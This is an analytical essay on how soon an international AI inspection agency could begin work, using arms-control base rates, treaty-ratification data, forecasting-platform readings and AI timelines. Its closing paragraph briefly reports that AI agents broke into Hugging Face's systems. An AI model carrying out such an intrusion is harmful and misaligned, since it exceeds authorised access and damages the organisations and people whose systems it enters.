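| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | Never | Never | Never | None | Not settled | No | Soviet Union refused |
| IAEA statute | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 1962 | 26 at the start | 18, including three of five named powers | No | No |
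| Non-Proliferation Treaty inspections | 1965 | 1968 | March 1970 | 1972 | At least 43 at the start | Three named powers and 40 others | IAEA | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | June 1997 | 87 at the start | Any 65 | No | Yes |
| Test-ban treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Never | Never | Almost 180 ratifications | All 44 named states | No | Only on paper |
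| Biological weapons protocol | January 1995 | Never | Never | Never | None | Not settled | No | United States refused |
| INF | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 2 | Both | No | Yes |
| START | 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 1995 | 2, later 5 | All | No | Yes |
| ABACC | November 1985 | July 1991 | December 1991 | 1991–92 | 2 | Both | No | Not involved |
| New START | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | April 2011 | 2 | Both | No | Yes |
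| Iraq | Ordered April 1991 | April 1991 | April 1991 | May 1991 | 1 target | None | IAEA, for nuclear sites | No |
| Syria | September 2013 | September 2013 | Applied at once | October 2013 | 1 new member | None | OPCW | No |
| Iran | 2013 | July 2015 | January 2016 | January 2014, under the interim accord | 7 states and the EU | None | IAEA | No |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only global treaty among these cases that opened the great powers to inspectors, and it took 17 years. Only four cases took less than five years from the first talks. One was New START, which had two parties, and in the other three, outside powers pressured a single country.

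### How many met the five-year test

A case passes the test if inspectors made their first visit within five years of the start of talks. The base rate is the share of comparable cases that passed, and the reference class is the set of cases chosen as comparable. For new global agencies (the Baruch Plan's authority, the IAEA, the OPCW, the test-ban organisation and the biological weapons organisation), the share is zero out of five. But five failures do not prove that the sixth attempt must fail. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

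*estimated chance = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)*

For new global agencies that gives 1 ÷ 7, or 14%. Other reference classes give very different answers:

| Reference class | Cases | Passed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New global agencies | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| The same, plus Non-Proliferation Treaty inspections | 6 | 0 | 13% |
| Two-party treaties, from the first talks | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| Two-party treaties, from the start of serious talks | 4 | 3 | 67% |
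| Inspections under pressure | 3 | 3 | 80% |
| Attempts to open great powers to inspection, from the first talks | 7 | 1 | 22% |
| The same, from the start of serious talks | 7 | 2 | 33% |
| All thirteen | 13 | 4 | 33% |

A forecast made before any talks have begun should count from the first talks, not from the start of "serious talks". Those began in 1985 for the INF Treaty and START, when the Soviet delegation returned to Geneva, and in 1990 for ABACC, when Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspections in principle. The earlier years produced little, but nobody in 1981 could have known that the talks would become serious in 1985.

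The 80% estimate for inspections under pressure is nearly useless for AI, because no one can put the United States or China under the pressure Iraq faced. The closest match is the seven attempts to open great powers to inspection, including the Baruch Plan, the test ban and the biological weapons protocol, which all failed. Counting only the four treaties that entered into force would raise the estimate from 22% to 33%, but only because it would exclude those three failures.

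All these figures are rough. Under the assumptions behind Laplace's rule, zero passes in five attempts leave a 90% chance that the true rate is between 1% and 39%. The rule also treats the cases as independent and equally relevant, but they are neither. The INF Treaty and START, for example, both depended on Gorbachev.

A single extra case can also change the result. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 despite pressure from the Security Council, and counting it would lower the estimate for inspections under pressure from 80% to 67%. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe passed the test and opened four of the five great powers to inspection. Adding it would raise the estimate for great powers from 22% to 30%. Governments must also have dropped some proposals before formal talks, and these leave little trace in the record.

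A more basic problem is that every case in the table had at least reached talks or an order, and AI has not. If there were an even chance of American-Chinese talks starting in early 2027, the 22% would fall to 11%. A later start would leave less time before the end of 2031. If talks opened in January 2029, negotiators would have three years, and only New START, of the seven attempts, took so little time.

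Arms control may also be a poor comparison for AI. War on the Rocks, an online journal on security, points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other. A country that expects to win a lasting monopoly on advanced AI may see no comparable reason for restraint. If so, even the 22% is too high, but it is too low if both governments come to fear the technology more than they fear each other, a situation with no close precedent in the table.

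### What larger samples of treaties show

Bigger datasets avoid some of the problems of hand-picked cases, but they contain less information about inspections. *Monitoring provisions* (Koremenos, 2016) found that 60% of treaties in a random sample set up some way to monitor compliance. Among disarmament agreements the share was 89%. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) reports that international organisations had a formal part in monitoring in 63% of disarmament agreements but in fewer than a quarter of other security agreements. An AI treaty that gave an agency some monitoring role would therefore be quite normal. But monitoring includes self-reporting, so these figures do not show how often states gave inspectors a right of entry. The sample also contains only treaties that states concluded.

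They do not manage it often. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the shortage with a mathematical model. Leaving out the discount for future gains, a state will keep its promise not to arm if:

*value of the deal × chance that cheating comes to light ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of cheating*

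Inspections make cheating more likely to be discovered, which makes an agreement easier to trust. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own government in a conflict. If they learn too much, that government may do better by breaking the agreement and using what they learned. Agreement is possible only if some level of access would reveal cheating without leaving the host vulnerable to attack, and for many weapons no such level exists.

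Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the 1920s and 1930s, when Britain resisted arms inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by its own means. The superpowers agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the risk to other secrets was fairly mild.

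For AI, the risk depends on what inspectors need to see. A rival learns little that it could use in a conflict by counting chips, but it could learn a great deal by examining training code. A treaty that relied mainly on counting chips would therefore have a better chance of agreement than one that required access to code.

Other scholars have blamed domestic politics for the scarcity of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks object mainly because inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them would be too dangerous to accept in return. In her book, Vaynman argues that domestic politics can also help arms control. When political upheaval makes a rival's intentions uncertain, a government that had written off co-operation may think it worth trying, provided the monitoring is strong. The INF Treaty fits this argument well, since it was negotiated under a new Soviet leader and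 an American president weakened by scandal. A new American president in 2029 could create a similar opportunity, but that would leave little time before a 2031 deadline.

Once governments have a text, entry into force usually takes a few years. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* gives the time from agreement to entry into force for two groups of treaties:

| Treaties | Number | Median ratifications required | Median years | Mean years |
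|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 29 | 5 | 3.56 | 4.13 |
| Other subjects | 21 | 20 | 1.86 | 3.42 |

The treaties on other subjects required four times as many ratifications but typically took about half as long to enter into force, so the number of ratifications is probably not the main cause of delay. These averages cover only treaties that entered into force, so they don't measure the risk that a treaty never will, as has happened with the test ban. At the 1.86-year median, an AI treaty would need an agreed text by early 2030 to be in force by the end of 2031, and inspectors would need to be ready by then.

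The content of a treaty also affects how quickly states ratify it. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2024) examines disarmament treaties from 1976 to 2020. States joined more slowly when a treaty imposed strong obligations or when they were in a rivalry with another state. They joined faster when its terms were precise and when it delegated more authority to third parties. An AI inspection treaty would impose strong obligations on two rivals, which would slow ratification. But giving the inspections to an agency might not add to the delay, and exact limits on chips and computation might shorten it.

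### Three timetables from January 2027

Suppose that formal talks began in January 2027 and moved exactly as fast as those on the IAEA, chemical weapons or intermediate-range missiles. The first inspection could come as early as 2030 or as late as 2044:

| Same pace as | Agreed text | In force | First inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute | Late 2029 | August 2030 | 2035 |
| Chemical treaty, from the 1980 working group | Mid-2039 | Early 2044 | Early 2044 |
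| Chemical treaty, from the 1984 draft | Mid-2035 | Early 2040 | Early 2040 |
| INF, from the first talks in 1981 | Early 2033 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2033 |
| INF, from the resumed talks in 1985 | Late 2029 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2030 |

Only the INF timetable that starts in 1985 leads to an inspection by the end of 2031. It assumes that the American and Chinese leaders are both ready to negotiate seriously next month, and their November summit gave little reason to expect that.

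Some parts of the old timetables do not apply to AI. Unlike the early IAEA's inspectors, AI inspectors would have large sites to visit from the start, and AI negotiators could copy most of the rules for challenge inspections that negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty had to write from scratch. But much of the equipment for checking what chips compute is still being designed, and a limit on training would restrict some of the most valuable companies in the world. Together, these differences would not obviously make a treaty faster.

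### Starting with a framework

Governments could agree on general principles first and add inspections in a later protocol. The ozone treaties are the strongest precedent for this approach. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 obliged its members to co-operate on research and exchange information about the ozone layer, but set no limits on the chemicals that damage it. The Montreal Protocol added limits in September 1987, two and a half years later, and took effect in January 1989.

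But the whole process took seven years, from when a United Nations working group began drafting the convention in January 1982 to when binding limits came into force. At that pace, if AI talks opened in January 2027, binding limits would come into force in January 2034.

The ozone talks also had advantages that AI talks may not have. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after the convention, and the danger became hard to dispute. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and DuPont, the largest, backed international limits in 1986. AI also has few leading developers, but its scientists still disagree about the danger, and its companies have no safe substitute to sell.

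The Montreal Protocol has no inspections. Members report their own production and trade. This works partly because scientists can measure the chemicals in the air, which is how they discovered in 2018 that someone was again making a banned one, CFC-11. They later traced much of it to eastern China. Training an AI model leaves no such trace in the air, so an AI framework might bring quick limits with weak verification, and governments would still have to negotiate inspectors' right of entry. That second stage can be slow. The climate convention's first binding protocol took effect more than a decade after the convention did.

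### Provisional application and borrowed agencies

Applying a treaty before it enters into force has rarely saved much time. Talks on conventional forces in Europe opened in March 1989, and 22 states signed the treaty in November 1990. Provisional application and inspections began in July 1992. The treaty formally entered into force that November, so provisional application saved less than four months.

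Provisional application could have saved far more time on the chemical treaty, which took 4.7 years to go from agreed text to entry into force. But inspectors would have had to be ready, and members would have needed laws to let inspectors into private factories. An American president who wanted to apply an AI treaty provisionally would face the same difficulty with private data centres.

Another possibility is to give the work to an existing agency. The IAEA's experience with safeguards would be valuable, but its statute is about nuclear energy. Amending the statute requires acceptance by two thirds of the agency's members, and a 1999 amendment to enlarge its board still lacked enough acceptances a quarter-century later. States could instead write a separate AI treaty and ask the IAEA to provide offices and administrative staff, which would not require an amendment.

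Scholefield and colleagues would rely on national AI safety institutes, which already employ people who test models, but a rival power might not accept the institutes' findings.

Using an existing agency saved between a few weeks and about a year in past cases. In Iraq, the IAEA started 26 days before the newly created UNSCOM. Finland's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect 3.6 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, whereas the first inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required a new agency, came 4.8 years after the text was agreed. An existing agency can shorten hiring and the writing of procedures, but not the argument over whether great powers should admit inspectors.

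### A small founding group

Starting with a few countries saves the most time, because fewer governments have to agree on the text. It also avoids having to choose whose ratifications should count. Twelve countries drafted the IAEA's statute in eight weeks, and an agreement between two countries can take effect as soon as both consent.

The 22 states that negotiated on conventional forces reached their first inspection in about 3.4 years, so a founding group need not be limited to two states. However, the 22 were organised in two alliances, which made the talks more like a two-party negotiation. An AI group might include the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

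A small group that included both the United States and China could not start until both were ready, and one without them would have little to inspect. Starting with a small group is therefore a good way to act once both countries are ready, but it would not make them ready.

### A crisis

A serious AI accident could create that opening. Past crises have produced agreements quickly, but not ones with inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial nuclear test ban within ten months. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986 led to a convention that took effect six months later. It requires governments to notify one another of nuclear accidents but does not let anyone inspect a reactor. Both times, governments agreed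 quickly by avoiding the issue of inspections, which they would have to settle to create an AI agency.

*Treaty-Following AI* similarly argues that states could enter talks in good faith after an AI crisis and still find the necessary monitoring too intrusive. The article proposes building AI agents that refuse to break a treaty their government has accepted, so that compliance depends less on inspectors. This could eventually help with how governments use AI agents, but other states would still need inspections to confirm that a government was running the agents it had promised to run.

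A large enough accident may well happen, though perhaps not soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62% and, if one occurs, the chance that it happens by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031, although combining medians this way is only approximate.

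Negotiations after the accident would also take time. The INF Treaty took 14 months from the Soviet draft to the first inspection, which is about the fastest two great powers have ever managed. On that schedule, the accident would have to happen by the autumn of 2030, and it would have to make both governments want inspections.

The same experts saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Governments can do that alone, and after an accident it would be the easier response.

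### What forecasters expect

Forecasters consider a new AI body fairly likely and a treaty between the United States and China unlikely. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, members of the public estimate the probability of future events, and the site combines their answers. The list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?* gave these readings in June 2026:

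| Event | Deadline | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI safety body with at least three G7 members | Before 2029 | 49% | 90 |
| International agency to oversee transformative AI | Before 2030 | 47% | 87 |
| AI treaty signed by the United States and China | Before 2030 | 12% | 31 |
| The same | Before 2035 | 36% | 31 |
| The same | Before 2040 | 45% | 31 |
| American-Chinese treaty limiting artificial general intelligence | Before 2030 | 5% | 110 |

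The 47% is less encouraging than it looks, because the question in Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight* (2023) does not mention inspections. Forecasters see only a 12% chance of an American-Chinese treaty by the same date, so most of them must be imagining an agency without a treaty between the two countries that matter most.

The treaty question, Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty* (2024), is closer to the subject. It covers whether the two countries will sign a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". Forecasters had become more pessimistic since an earlier reading, which put the chance of this by 2030 at 19%. But the probability of a new safety body had apparently risen from the 35% in Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*. All these readings predate the September call for an international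 institution and the Super Intelligence Dialogue, so the forecasts may have changed since.

They can still serve as a check on the base rates. If the probability of a signed treaty rises steadily from 12% at the start of 2030 to 36% at the start of 2035, it will be about 19% by mid-2031. The two countries would have to sign by roughly then to have inspectors at work by the end of the year, since the INF Treaty took seven months to go from signing to inspections. If half of such treaties included binding inspections, the chance of a first inspection by the end of 2031 would be a little under 10%. This is close to the 11% obtained earlier from past cases and an assumed even chance of prompt talks. The agreement only weakly supports either figure, because each depends on a guess of one half and only 31 people answered the treaty question.

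Foreign policy experts are also pessimistic. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, surveyed 362 people between April and June 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. More than 80% expected AI governance in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent. Asked what might lead to a binding multilateral agreement, respondents most often answered a deal between the United States and China. More than 70% thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent. The sample was not representative, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America, so the survey is weak evidence of what Chinese experts expect.

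### AI progress as a deadline

An agency that opens in the 2030s may be too late for the developments that prompted calls for it. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of a more modest "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The median forecast on Metaculus for the first "weakly general" AI system is June 2028, with a middle range of late 2026 to early 2032.

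Even on the fastest timetable, the first inspection would come in spring 2030, two years after OpenAI's target. Inspections would begin seven years after that target at the IAEA's pace, and at least twelve years after it at the chemical treaty's.

Company leaders have commercial reasons to sound confident, and other experts expect AGI much later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert date of 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, if AGI arrives this century. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. Part of the gap between company leaders and the panel comes from how they define AGI. The panel's AGI must outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel must agree that it exists.

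The panel may also be too cautious about the near term. In spring 2026 its median expert expected the best AI system to reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had already measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. Progress since then gives more reason to take the early dates seriously.

If the early dates are right, automated researchers would probably speed up gains in algorithmic efficiency. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability now falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 38 over the 3.3 years from the start of talks to a first inspection on the faster INF timetable. If automation made the yearly fall ninefold, the factor would be about 1,400, and a limit on computation that seemed strict when talks began would permit far more capable models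 by the time inspectors arrived.

A treaty could reduce this problem by letting the agency change its own limits. MIRI's agency treaty would let the director-general change them immediately in an emergency, but keeping a change beyond thirty days would require the council's approval. If the agency came late, though, the first powerful models would already exist, and inspectors could not recall copies of them. The agency could still check how many chips each country had and help prevent the next, more dangerous generation, but it would offer very little to a government worried mainly about the first automated researcher.

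In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give a reason to worry less about the delay. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that people and organisations will be slow to change how they work, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. If so, an agency that opened in 2035 could still be in time for much of what AI does to society, though it might be the wrong institution. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence, and inspecting a few large data centres would do little to strengthen it. Negotiators would have more time in a slower transition, but they would also feel less pressure to reach an agreement quickly.

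Their argument is more convincing for the economy than for security. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, whereas an attacker needs only one capable model and a vulnerable target. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any institution having to adopt them first. The relevant date for such dangers is when developers first build the ability, and an agency that started work in 2035 would have no say over anything they had built by then.
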